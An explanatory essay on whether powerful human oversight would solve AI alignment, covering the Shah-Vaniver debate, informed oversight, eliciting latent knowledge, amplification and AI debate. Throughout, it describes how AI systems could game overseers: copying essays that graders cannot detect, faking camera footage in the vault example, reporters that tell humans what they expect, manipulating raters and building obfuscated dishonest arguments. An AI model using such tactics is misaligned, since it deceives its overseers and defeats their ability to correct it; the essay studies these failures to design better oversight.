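# Would sufficiently powerful human oversight solve AI alignment? The argument and the objections

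## The claim that enough oversight would solve alignment

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what people want from them. In 2022 Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a newsletter on the field, claimed in an online discussion that "a sufficiently powerful oversight process would solve AI alignment". He was imagining overseers who know everything their AI knows, and he thought they could understand the system completely and rebuild it to be safe. A forum member who writes as Vaniver did not believe the claim, and the two argued about it in a handful of comments.

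Their exchange is in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a comment thread that closed a series of debates run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about AI. Vaniver had asked why some of the debaters seemed to offer statements that were merely "not absurd" instead of saying what they expected to happen. Shah replied that some such statements are teaching devices, and his example was the one about oversight, which he never offered as a forecast.

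### Training, overseers and two ways to miss

Engineers do not write a modern AI system line by line. They start with a neural network, a very large collection of numbers that together determine how the system responds to an input. A training algorithm runs the network on many examples, scores each output, and nudges the numbers in whatever direction would have raised the score. After enough rounds the network does well by that score, and nobody has had to write down how. The rule that produces the score is the training objective, and often it consists of human opinion. Shah and Yudkowsky, in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, the dialogue that prompted much of the thread, consider a system that drafts replies to emails and tweets while a user marks each reply as good or bad. (Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and is the best-known pessimist in the field.)

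The overseer is the person, group, or team of people and AI assistants that judges such a system and can correct it. The oversight process is everything the overseer uses to inspect the system, judge it and act on that judgement.

Outer alignment means that the training objective rewards what the designers want. A call centre that wants satisfied customers but pays its staff by the number of calls they finish per hour has an outer alignment failure, because the staff who respond best to the pay scheme will hurry people off the phone.

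Inner alignment means that the trained system pursues the training objective, including in situations unlike its training. For example, an instructor might mark a learner driver, strictly and correctly, on obeying the speed limit in a town where every limit is 50. The learner may come away with the rule "drive at 50", which earns her perfect marks until she reaches a street with a lower limit, such as one with a school on it.

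Yudkowsky gives grimmer examples of both failures. For the inner failure, he cites natural selection, which selected our ancestors on one criterion, roughly how many copies of their genes they passed on, and produced people who build Moon rockets without caring much about that criterion. For the outer failure, he points out that human raters make systematic errors, so a system that learns exactly what produces the ratings will also learn those errors, and will learn that manipulating the raters raises the score. He thinks a powerful system aimed perfectly at such an objective would kill everyone. Shah agrees that the inner failure is a fundamental problem in the sense that it could happen, but not that it almost certainly will.

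Ignorance seems to be a common cause of both failures. Raters reward a manipulative reply because they do not see the manipulation, and overseers release a system with the wrong goal because the goal has not yet shown in its behaviour. Being smarter than the system would not be enough to fix this. In the dialogue, Shah mentions a student who gets away with plagiarism under a smarter teacher, which is possible because only the student knows where the essay came from. Shah's thought experiment therefore assumes that the overseer knows what the system knows.

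### Stories that pump intuitions

Shah called his sentence an intuition pump, a thought experiment built to make a conclusion feel plausible without proving it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term. Dennett (1996), in *Chapter 10 "INTUITION PUMPS"*, recalls that he first used it to disparage John Searle's Chinese room. In Searle's story, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters, and his written answers convince people outside that somebody in the room understands the language. Searle concluded that a computer running a program understands no more than the man does. Dennett answered that this was a story rather than a proper argument, since it works by getting the listener to say "Aha!", but he did not think that disqualified it. He also counted Plato's cave and Hobbes's state of nature as intuition pumps, and he regarded them as the real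 legacy of philosophy.

Dennett tells good intuition pumps from bad ones with a method he got from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, which is to treat the story as a device with many settings and "turn all the knobs". In *An Introduction to Intuition Pumps*, he compares this to finding out what an unfamiliar gadget does. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, an essay that collects his remarks, lists five knobs that he and Hofstadter found on Searle's Chinese room: what the system is made of, how accurate the computation is, how large the system is, what sort of being sits inside, and how fast that being works. If the conclusion holds as the settings change, it probably rests on something real, but if it disappears when a detail that shouldn't matter is changed, that detail was producing it. Searle wrote of "bits of paper", and Hofstadter thought the phrase led readers to picture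 a program many orders of magnitude too small to hold a conversation.

Dennett also thought a well-made intuition pump could be useful in two ways. Either the intuition is reliable and the story keeps readers from making a tempting mistake, or the intuition still seems doubtful and the story helps readers notice what is wrong with its assumptions. Shah intended his pump for the first purpose, but Vaniver ended up using it for the second.

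Times Higher Education's *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking, by Daniel C. Dennett*, a review of Dennett's 2013 book, objects to the label "intuition pump" because "intuition" makes thought experiments sound like hunches, when they often draw on conceptual truths and the demand for consistency. Shah's claim is a hunch if the overseers are ordinary people, but close to true by definition if they are powerful enough.

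### What Shah argues, and against whom

Shah imagines an oversight process that knows everything the model knows, then tries to tell a story in which the AI still causes a disaster. He reports "noticing I can no longer tell a good story of doom" and concludes that such oversight would solve alignment.

He devised this to answer people who hold that the choice of oversight process makes no difference, because a malicious superintelligence will always be able to game it, and so everyone dies. Their claim covers all oversight processes, so a single process that no system could game would refute it. If they mean the claim as a matter of principle, even an imaginary process is enough.

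A pessimist can concede that oversight could work in principle and still argue that a superintelligence will game every oversight process people manage to build in time. Shah's story does not refute this claim, but it changes the question from whether oversight can ever work to how far attainable oversight falls short of what would be enough. Researchers can make progress in closing that gap, which would be impossible if no oversight could ever work.

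Shah also limited the claim. When Vaniver took "solve alignment" to promise a good future, Shah replied that he meant only that such oversight would solve two technical problems, outer and inner alignment, not that this would be enough for a good future. He said the scheme is not competitive, meaning that it could not come close to matching less careful ways of building AI on cost and performance. He set aside the case in which somebody steals the code. If users cannot settle which of their own conflicting wishes should count, he considers that their problem to solve, not part of what he means by alignment.

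Shah had argued the same way about debate in his dialogue with Yudkowsky. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides who is right. When Yudkowsky asked for details, Shah described a version he called stupidly inefficient. A human poses a question, two copies of the same network each give an answer and then argue, the human picks the better answer, and training rewards the winner. Shah immediately agreed that it was not competitive. In the thread he explained that he had wanted an existence proof for the technical properties and had left out the social ones. It is reasonable to ask whether a method could work at all before asking whether it is efficient enough to use, but people who hear only the first answer will be more optimistic than they should be.

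### The perfect engine

Vaniver suspected that Shah was extrapolating from the idea that more oversight had always brought more alignment to the conclusion that unlimited oversight must bring complete alignment. He compared this to saying that an infinitely good engine would make a perfect car. That doesn't sound sensible if car quality is a product of several inputs, each passed through a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve that climbs steeply and then flattens out), though it does to somebody used to seeing cars improve with their engines.

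For example, suppose a car's quality is Q = s(x) · s(y) · s(z), where x, y and z measure the engine, the brakes and the steering, and s(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) runs from 0 to 1. If each factor is now 0.6, Q is 0.216, and improving the engine raises Q at a rate of about 0.086 per unit of x. If that rate held, Q would reach 1, a perfect car, after about nine more units. In fact, Q stays below 0.36 however good the engine becomes, because the factors for the brakes and the steering are still 0.6.

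Shah thought the comparison to a car with a perfect engine failed on the point it was meant to support. He could explain how such a car might still kill its driver if the steering broke, but he could not explain how an AI would get past an overseer who knows everything it knows. He based his conclusion on being unable to find a way. This is a sound answer to the charge of extrapolating, because he considered the limiting case directly rather than inferring it from a trend.

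Shah conceded that production functions are useful here in one way, because they prompt people to think of an input's complements and then imagine disasters in which those complements are missing. Vaniver offered three such stories. In the first, the overseers see the flaw but cannot afford to re-engineer the system. In the second, they approve a plan that looks excellent everywhere they check. In the third, somebody steals the code before the repair is finished. Shah answered that he had never thought the scheme competitive and had wanted to ignore theft. He found the second story implausible, since such well-informed overseers should notice if an AI was polishing its information to convince them.

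Vaniver also objected to the word "sufficiently", comparing the claim to saying that sufficient money could solve any problem. That statement can never turn out false, because any sum that fails was by definition not sufficient. Vaniver would rather ask what money cannot buy. The objection is fair against the slogan, but it has less force against the longer version, where Shah specifies that the overseer has the model's own knowledge and so gives critics something to dispute.

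Vaniver accepted that Shah had meant only the technical problems, but still doubted that realistically powerful oversight would solve either of them on its own. He admitted that he did not find his own objection about inner alignment very compelling, and expected to think of a better one. Shah called the sentence a throwaway reference and suggested dropping it.

### When no failure comes to mind

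Failing to think of a disaster is evidence that there is none, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely one was to think of it. If p is the probability, before a search, that some failure exists, and d is the probability that the search would find it if it does, then the probability of a failure after the search finds nothing is p(1 − d)/(1 − pd). When p is 50%, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability to about 9% if d is 90%, but only to about 41% if d is 30%.

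For cars d is high, because drivers have been watching steering fail for more than a century. It is lower for an overseer who knows everything an advanced AI knows, because nobody has ever met one and the scenario is only a single phrase, with hardly any parts to inspect. Shah could imagine the steering breaking because everybody knows that a car has steering, but it is harder to name the part that would break in a machine nobody has described. This difference must explain some of the contrast he draws between the two cases.

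Shah applies the stricter rule himself elsewhere. When he and Yudkowsky tried in the dialogue to say which wrong goal a trained system would end up with, Shah was content to say that good concrete stories are predictably missing in this case and that "this does not mean we are safe". Yudkowsky adds that the people searching may lack what the security expert Bruce Schneier calls a "security mindset", the habit of asking how to break a scheme instead of how it might succeed. He says this habit is rare even among computer security people.

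Two points support Shah's position. First, no engineering project could meet a demand for proof that no failure exists. Shah similarly says in the dialogue that he often agrees a guarantee of safety would require solving some problem, but does not conclude that without a solution everyone is nearly certain to die. Second, Vaniver tried to break the claim in public, and most of what he found lay outside the narrow version of it, which should raise d somewhat.

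Shah also identified a gap himself. Overseers might understand the exact program that the AI runs, and how it came to be that way, and still fail to predict what happens when it runs for a long time. He shared his intuition that it "still feels like they'd do fine".

Another worry is that the imagined overseer may be impossible. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, warned in the thread that people describe hopeful scenarios by listing properties and lose track of which ones are incompatible. He compared this to claiming to picture a number that is both even and odd. Pointing out that 14 is even and 7 is odd doesn't show that one number can be both. Vaniver added that anyone who treats the two properties as independent will conclude that a quarter of all numbers have both. Shah replied that assuming independence can also make a combination seem too rare. It implies that one in eight numbers is both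 even and divisible by 4, when the true share is one in four. Both agree that problems arise when someone searches through many candidate solutions and keeps the ones that look best, but Shah denies that he reasons this way.

Shah's overseer combines properties that could conflict. It has to know everything that a far more capable system knows, and it has to remain human enough that its approval still counts as ours. Shah gives no concrete example with both properties. Dennett's rule of thumb is that a thought experiment gets less useful the further it departs from reality, though he raises the obvious counterexample himself, Galileo's choice to ignore friction. But an experimenter can keep polishing a surface and watch the result approach the frictionless one. We can't tell from the limiting case whether oversight behaves that way, with each improvement adding some safety.

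### Four readings of unlimited oversight

Much of the disagreement comes from one knob that neither man had set explicitly at the start, which is what the overseers actually get.

| Reading | What the overseers have | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Available on request | A true answer to any question about the AI | Questions nobody thinks of asking |
| Understood at no cost | Everything the AI knows, grasped at once | Results the AI has not foreseen either; doubts about their own wishes |
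| Self-knowledge included | The same, with equal insight into themselves | Unforeseen results; conflicts between wishes that they now see clearly |
| Logical omniscience | Every logical consequence of what they know | Almost nothing that concerns oversight |

Vaniver mostly had the on-request reading in mind, which he called perfect transparency, and he noted that this might be unfair to Shah. On this reading, the overseers can look anywhere but may not do so. He compared it to ordinary software, where programmers fix the bugs that visibly stop a program from working, while other bugs remain until somebody writes a test for them or a user or attacker finds them. The claim is weakest on this reading because it depends on the diligence of the people asking.

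Shah's own wording, an oversight process that "knows everything the model knows", fits the reading in which understanding takes no effort. The overseers then don't have to think of the right questions to ask. But their knowledge is still limited by the model's, so if a plan has a fatal side effect that the AI missed, they miss it too. Shah would not call that an alignment failure. Vaniver remarked that "accidental deaths are deaths too", but agreed that it can make sense to treat the AI's competence as a separate problem.

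In the first counterexample that occurred to Vaniver, he can read the AI's every thought but cannot see how his own mind works. Insight into the overseers themselves answers this counterexample. Vaniver granted that his objection about outer alignment would be considerably weaker if Shah's unlimited oversight included either effortless understanding or oversight of the humans too.

Logical omniscience would give overseers much more power. A logically omniscient person knows everything that follows from what he knows, so anyone who had learned the rules of chess would know the best move in every position. Vaniver observed that with this power he could find the future with the highest expected utility and take the action that begins it, without understanding why that action was a good idea. Shah agreed that such solutions are "cheating" and reveal little about how hard alignment is in practice.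 Logically omniscient overseers could work out the best action without an AI, so they would no longer be checking its proposals. Nothing could game them either, but the pessimists Shah set out to answer were not worried about overseers with this power.

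## What it means for an overseer to know everything the AI knows

Shah's claim requires an overseer who knows everything the AI knows. In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked how anyone could get into that position, and he called the difficulty the informed oversight problem. An informed overseer can find out everything the AI knows that is relevant to how good a proposed action is. That excludes much of the AI's knowledge. For example, someone who judges an AI's essays doesn't need to know what it knows about chess.

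### A good essay that may be copied

Christiano's example is an AI that is asked for original work but may plagiarise, as Shah's student did to get past a smarter teacher. Suppose an original essay is worth 5 to the overseer, an honest but mediocre one 3, and a copied one −10, because publishing it would ruin her. The AI finds a brilliant essay in an obscure journal and hands it in. The overseer has never seen it and thinks there is a 10% chance that an essay this good is a copy, so she scores it 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−10) = 3.5. A mediocre essay, which nobody would bother to copy, scores 3. Training therefore pushes the AI towards copying, although an overseer who knew the essay was copied would have scored it −10.

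The overseer need not have made a mistake. Perhaps exactly one in ten essays of this quality is a copy. But the AI doesn't choose its essay at random, and it knows whether it is handing in a copy. The overseer has to give copies and original essays of this quality the same score.

More suspicion doesn't help much. If she thinks the chance of copying is p, a good essay scores 5 − 15p, which falls below 3 once p is above about 13%. Above that level, there is no longer an incentive to copy or to write a good essay.

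| Essay | True worth | Score at 10% suspicion | Score at 20% suspicion | Informed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 3.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Mediocre, honest | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Copied | −10 | 3.5 | 2 | −10 |

In a post on adequate oversight, Christiano wrote down what an AI maximises when an overseer with limited evidence scores its actions:

Σ V(a | E₀) · P(E₀)

Here E₀ is the evidence the overseer might hold when she gives her score, V(a | E₀) is her estimate of how good action a is given that evidence, and P(E₀) is the AI's probability that she will hold it. The sum runs over all the evidence she might hold. It equals the AI's own estimate of the action if the AI would agree with her score whatever evidence she has. That happens when the AI knows nothing relevant beyond her evidence and both draw the same conclusions from it. The sum and the AI's estimate differ for the copied essay,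 because she estimates 3.5 when she finds no source, while the AI, which knows there is one, would estimate −10.

The formula also shows that an overseer can do well on partial information, because the AI's incentive to copy depends on how likely it thinks she is to catch it. If the AI expects her to find the source 4% of the time, copying earns 0.04 × (−10) + 0.96 × 3.5 = 2.96, which is less than the honest mediocre essay earns. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* builds a training method on this, following Jeremy Bentham's rule that a punishment must grow as it becomes less certain. If the overseer catches only one copied essay in a thousand, she needs a penalty of about 500 instead of 10, and if the chance of detection is zero, no penalty is large enough. With such a large penalty, she must almost never accuse an honest author, or she will wipe out the reward for original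 work as well. A training algorithm also responds only to penalties that actually occur, and it may run for a long time before one does.

### Why being smarter is not enough

Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry on a website that explained alignment concepts, shows how a strong overseer can fail to oversee a weak AI. In one example, the AI solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and hands in part of its grid. The overseer wants to know whether this part belongs to any complete solution. She can solve the puzzle faster than the AI did, but she will probably find a different solution. She would then still not know whether the AI's part can be completed, because she hasn't thought of the solution it came from.

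Cryptography provides clearer cases. A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose the AI picks a secret input and publishes only the output. The AI knows whether the input began with 111 because it chose the input, but an overseer cannot work this out from the output, however clever she is.

In both cases the AI could easily prove that its answer was good by showing the rest of the grid or the secret input, and the overseer could reward it for doing so. Proving this is harder when the overseer wants a picture of a cat that contains no hidden message, because there is no short proof that a message is absent, as there is when one is present. A comment on the Arbital entry concludes that the difficult part is getting the AI that proposed an action to give the arguments against it. Real plans will have many arguments on both sides.

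### Beliefs that already contain the model's

"Everything the model knows" is hard to define because a neural network doesn't come with a list of its beliefs. Christiano tried to define it in *Towards formalizing universality*. He treats the overseer's answers to questions as her beliefs. For the model, he is deliberately generous and counts any belief that some reasonable method would ascribe to it. One method is to read the model's own answers. Another is to assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves what it must believe about the position. A third is to look at how the output depends on the facts. If a program prints 1 for some number, and would have printed 0 had that number not been prime, then in a sense it knows that the number is prime. The method must not supply the knowledge it ascribes to the model, though Christiano admits that he has no exact test for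 this.

He then has to say what it means for one set of beliefs to be better informed than another. It would be too much to require that the overseer's estimate always be closer to the truth, because even a true piece of evidence sometimes pushes an estimate in the wrong direction. Instead he asks whom a third party would trust. Write 𝔼₁ for the overseer's expectations, 𝔼₂ for the model's, and 𝔼 for those of the third party, which in practice is us. The overseer's beliefs dominate the model's if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

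𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼₁, 𝔼₂)] = 𝔼[𝔼₁[X] | Φ(𝔼₁, 𝔼₂)].

This condition means that whatever we learn about what the overseer and the AI believe, we still expect the overseer's estimate to be right on average. The uninformed overseer in the essay example is far from meeting it. If we learned that she values the essay at 3.5 and that the AI would value it at −10 based on what it knows about the source, we would believe −10.

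Christiano calls an overseer universal if she dominates every model she might face. No fixed overseer could do this, so he lets her resources grow with the model and hopes that she only needs to be slightly more powerful than it.

Universality would solve the informed oversight problem. Suppose an AI that maximises the overseer's score chooses one action over another. Then the overseer believes that the chosen action is at least as good as the other. Since we trust her beliefs over the AI's and over our own, we must believe it too. Shah says he finds this use of universality the most convincing, because the problem was that the overseer did not know everything the AI knew.

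An overseer can meet this standard without understanding the whole model. Christiano's example is linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. A person who runs a regression probably ends up knowing everything the fitted line "knows", although finding the line by hand would have been much more work. Similarly, the overseer needs to know the facts a model has picked up, but doesn't need to follow every operation the model performs with them. The overseer in Shah's story is therefore easier to imagine than his talk of understanding the system completely would suggest.

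Knowing everything the AI knows is still a demanding requirement. Suppose two people, Alice and Bob, are in a room, and a model predicts what will happen there by simulating every atom. A reasonable method of ascribing beliefs might ascribe beliefs about Alice and Bob to the model, even though it has no concept of a person. The overseer would then have to work out facts such as "Alice is angry" from the positions of atoms.

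Critics of the definition point out that behaviour alone never establishes what a system believes. A chess program that loses its queen may have misjudged the position or may have wanted to lose. Christiano's definition is broad enough to avoid choosing between these interpretations, because the overseer has to compete with both. But this breadth also makes the definition depend heavily on a vague phrase, "reasonable method".

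Another limit is that dominance is relative to whoever is trusting the overseer. If I know something that she does not, she isn't universal from my point of view. Dominance also doesn't rule out bad luck, because an AI may bet on an assumption that the overseer considers silly and turn out to be right. But if the overseer is universal, we should not expect the AI to have an edge over her.

### The diamond in the vault

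Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turned the gap between what an overseer knows and what a model knows into a concrete research problem. They imagine a vault that guards a diamond, with a camera inside and too much machinery for any human to operate, so an AI operates it. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. Another part searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted video people like. Some of these sequences stop a thief, but others leave a fake on the pedestal or make the camera show a diamond that is gone, and the predicted video looks just as good.

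The predictor must have worked out what happens to the camera, or it could not have predicted the picture. Christiano and colleagues call this knowledge latent because it is in the predictor but does not appear in the video. More cameras would help for a while, but a strong enough AI might fool those too, and Christiano and colleagues dislike a situation in which people keep adding sensors to defend the diamond against their own security system.

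To let overseers question the AI, engineers can attach a second output to its network, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions in plain language, such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train the reporter on cases that people understand, such as those where a weak AI operates the vault and tampers so clumsily that everybody notices. They hope it will still answer truthfully in cases that nobody understands.

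The report describes two reporters that this training could produce. To compare them, it assumes that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which, that can be used to calculate how likely each state of affairs is. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human's might have a single variable for where the diamond is. The first reporter, the direct translator, converts the predictor's variables into the human's. If a thief has swapped the diamond for a convincing fake, it looks through the points in space, finds the diamond in the thief's bag, and answers that the diamond is gone. The second, the human simulator, works out what a human would conclude from the predicted video and the actions alone, and gives that as its answer. In the same case, it answers that the diamond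 is safe.

The two reporters give the same answers in every case that people understand, so the honest one cannot earn a higher training score. Human mistakes can make it score lower than the simulator. If people mislabel ten of a thousand training cases, the translator matches 990 of the labels, while the simulator can match all thousand.

Harder training cases don't solve the problem either. A human could operate the vault, secretly tamper with it, and supply the true answer, which would expose a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer. But a reporter could instead simulate an observer who thinks of every trick a human might think of. It would pass the training and still fail when the AI used a trick that depends on physics nobody knows. Another proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator so often gives the answer "the diamond is safe". *ELK prize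 results*, from the Alignment Research Center, which also issued the report, gives a counterexample: a dishonest reporter can vary its answers by picking at random among the stories that fit the video.

The Alignment Research Center works through a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for a conceivable case in which it fails. This resembles Shah's search for a story of doom, except that the breaker keeps finding one. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the center called the problem "unsolved in the worst case" and added that such failures may or may not come up in practice. The counterexamples show that nobody had found a method that rules out human simulators, but they are not evidence that ordinary training usually produces them.

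Friedl et al. (2026) state the problem formally with causal influence diagrams, graphs of how an agent's decisions depend on the world and affect it. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* tries to distinguish predictions in which the diamond really stays in the vault from those in which it only appears to, without requiring answers in words.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model on feedback of varying quality while telling it how well informed each evaluator is, then asking it in use for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This could work well if the model has learned what makes a better-informed evaluator change her mind. But no training example comes from an ideal evaluator, and the examples are equally consistent with a model that answers as a slightly better human would.

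### Having the thoughts and following them

An overseer who had all the numbers in a neural network would have access to everything the AI knows but would have learned nothing. Vaniver's perfect transparency describes this kind of access, whereas Shah's wording implies that she understands what the AI knows. Arbital makes the same distinction about its own examples, where the overseer can use the AI's thoughts only if she understands something about how its mind works.

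A sceptic can also doubt that readable thoughts would help. If people cannot tell whether an AI's plan for an economy will have good consequences, they may not be able to tell from the million steps of reasoning behind it either. Even if every step were in plain English, they would have to know which steps matter. They could ask the AI, but its answer would depend on what it considers important, which is part of what they wanted to check.

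This objection is strongest for complicated plans whose merits are a matter of judgement, and much weaker for the vault. There, the overseer wants to know whether the diamond is on its pedestal, and an honest "no" is enough for her to reject the plan, even if she could never follow how the thief fooled the camera. Knowing a few plain facts like this might let her catch many disasters, but only if somebody thinks to ask for them and the reporter is a translator.

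Shah assumes an overseer who already knows everything the AI knows, so the difficulty doesn't arise. To get closer to that position, a real overseer needs a method for turning access into understanding, or at least into well-founded trust. The two best-known candidates, amplification and debate, both break a hard judgement into pieces that a person can handle.

### Amplification

Alignment researcher Beth Barnes described amplification in an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021). First, engineers train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then does a larger task by splitting it up and passing the parts to the model. A second model learns to imitate the person and the first model working together, the person uses this second model as an assistant, and the cycle repeats.

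The imitated team grows quickly. If the person hands out ten sub-questions each time, the second model stands in for 11 people, the third for 111, and the sixth for 111,111, although each round involves only one real person and some assistants. An overseer with such help might match a model that no individual could. This idea led to Christiano's question about universality, which is whether a large enough team of humans can do any kind of reasoning that works, or whether some kinds are fundamentally beyond them. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that amplification and debate are closely related, since a debate also narrows down to a claim that a person can check.

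### Debate and what a weak judge can decide

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, the method Shah described to Yudkowsky, as a way to get the arguments against an answer from a second AI. The two AIs take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the one that gave the most useful true information. In the paper's example, the AIs are asked where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears a single line of argument, but if both debaters are strong, it is evidence about all the others, because each debater would have switched to a better line if there were one.

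The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say this is an empirical matter, but they support it with a theorem about an idealised version of the game. In this version, the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The judge is a computer program limited to polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³.

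A judge who works alone can answer the questions that he can solve in polynomial time, the class P. If one AI may give him a hint, he can answer those whose solutions he can check, the class NP. With two debaters, Alice wins if she has an opening such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further reply, and so on, until the judge H accepts:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

Here q is the question, the x's are the statements, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Each further statement allows harder questions. If the number of statements can grow polynomially, the questions that fit this pattern are exactly those in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. So for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who will reach the correct answer if the debaters are perfect.

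Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle such a large question. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. Bob asks her for the count in each half. She says there are four below 8, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, where there are only two. Bob challenges the second count, so she has to split that range again. Because her counts must add up to a false total, at least one of them is always false. After four splits she is left claiming that 15 is prime, which the judge can refute by dividing by 3. For numbers of up to a hundred binary digits, the debate takes about a hundred splits, while a complete count would have to cover more than 10³⁰ numbers.

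The judge gets the correct answer to the question he asked but never learns where the primes are, so he falls far short of knowing everything the debaters know. In the vault example, debate would let the overseer trust the answer about the diamond, but she wouldn't learn about something she never thought to ask about unless a debater raised it as an objection to the plan.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

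Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies only, and do not expect real training to reach all of PSPACE. The assumption of unlimited computing power matters a great deal. In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know which half contains the lie. If he has no more computing power than Alice, she may be able to build an argument with a flaw that neither of them can find. Barnes and Christiano named such arguments "obfuscated arguments".

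Barnes and Christiano illustrate such arguments with a number more than 600 digits long. Cryptographers know it is a product of smaller primes, but nobody has published those primes. A dishonest debater claims the number is prime, arguing that it has no prime factor below some chosen value and none above it. The honest debater can prove that the conclusion is false, but would have to factor the number to say which half of the argument is wrong. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the honest argument looks so much simpler. But when people debated physics problems, dishonest debaters came up with arguments that the judges could not tell from honest ones.

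But honest arguments are often long too. Suppose an argument has a hundred steps and is sound only if they all hold. If exactly one step is flawed, a judge who checks one at random has a 1% chance of finding it. If he knows only that each step is independently 99% likely to hold, he should give the argument just a 37% chance of being sound. One debater says there is surely a flaw somewhere, the other says there isn't, and neither can offer specific evidence. Amplification has the same weakness, since a person may split a question into parts that no assistant can answer reliably.

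*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the unrealistic assumption. In its protocols, the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps to win, even against an opponent who can take exponentially many. But the debaters must write out in full an argument that a human could judge. For a large program, that would mean documenting why every part works. The original game was attractive because it didn't require this.

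### Asking for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debates and changes the second debater's task. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only gives each subclaim a probability and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

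If Alice has built an obfuscated argument, she doesn't know where its flaw is either. Bob can spread his doubt over the subclaims, and she can't show that any of his probabilities is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth, using not much more computation than she does. They use this to show that an honest Alice with a suitable argument can always win, and that an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice, whether or not her argument is suitable.

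A suitable argument has to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims must not greatly change the probability of its main claim. An argument that needs all of a hundred subclaims is unstable. If Bob lowers each from certainty to 99%, the argument may no longer support its conclusion at all, depending on how the failures overlap. But if the conclusion follows whenever at least half of the subclaims hold, the same doubts leave it at least 98% likely. For a programmer, this means supplying enough tests that the code would still be credible if any one of them were misleading.

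If Alice knows something true but has only unstable arguments for it, she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as an error on the side of safety, because no judge could tell her case from an obfuscated lie. So the protocol reduces the risk that the overseer will believe something false, but it leaves the overseer ignorant of some true things that the AI knows. Shah's overseer needs to avoid false beliefs and also know those truths.

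The proof also assumes that human judgement on the smallest questions is correct, and that both "yes" and "no" answers have proofs that can be checked with the help of that judgement. It describes an equilibrium, in which Alice settles on a strategy and Bob finds his best response, but doesn't show that training will reach it. Because the guarantee holds on average, a dishonest Alice could still occasionally succeed, which would matter if one success were enough for a catastrophe. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly, and this is a reason for some caution about the result.

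### Knowledge that did not come from arguments

Debate checks step-by-step reasoning, but a neural network also acquires knowledge by picking up patterns from huge amounts of data. An experienced doctor may be right that a patient looks ill without being able to explain why. Barnes and Christiano doubted that debate would work well for such knowledge, because a debater who has only an intuition based on many cases cannot break it into steps for the judge.

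Christiano and colleagues therefore assume the best case, in which debate and amplification yield honest AI assistants who do science for us and explain the results, and argue that the vault may still be unsafe. Training might discover things about the world with far less compute than any process that humans can follow. They compare this to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does would probably take much more compute to train. With a fixed amount of compute, the assistants may not catch up with the predictor, and a reporter that simulates the best-informed human would miss whatever the predictor has learned that this human doesn't know.

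This counterexample has less force against Shah than it may seem, because it depends on resources being limited. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that takes only slightly more resources than training the unsafe model, and Shah never claimed that his scheme would be competitive. With unlimited time, the assistants could keep working until they knew what the predictor knows.

Another obstacle is that the best model of the world may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "thief". Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the program that runs our universe from the aliens who simulate it. We could watch the program run step by step and still have to find out which parts of it are the things we care about. They thought people might find the right correspondence within a few years of looking, and that it might be obvious once found. But they could not describe how people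 would recognise it for every model that might come up.

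## How close present methods come to full information

Nobody can directly measure how much of an AI's knowledge reaches its overseer, because that would take a complete list of what the AI knows. Researchers instead plant a hint, a bad habit or a wrong answer and count how often an overseer finds it. This shows how well a method finds the kind of thing they planted, but gives little evidence of how well it finds things that nobody has thought of planting.

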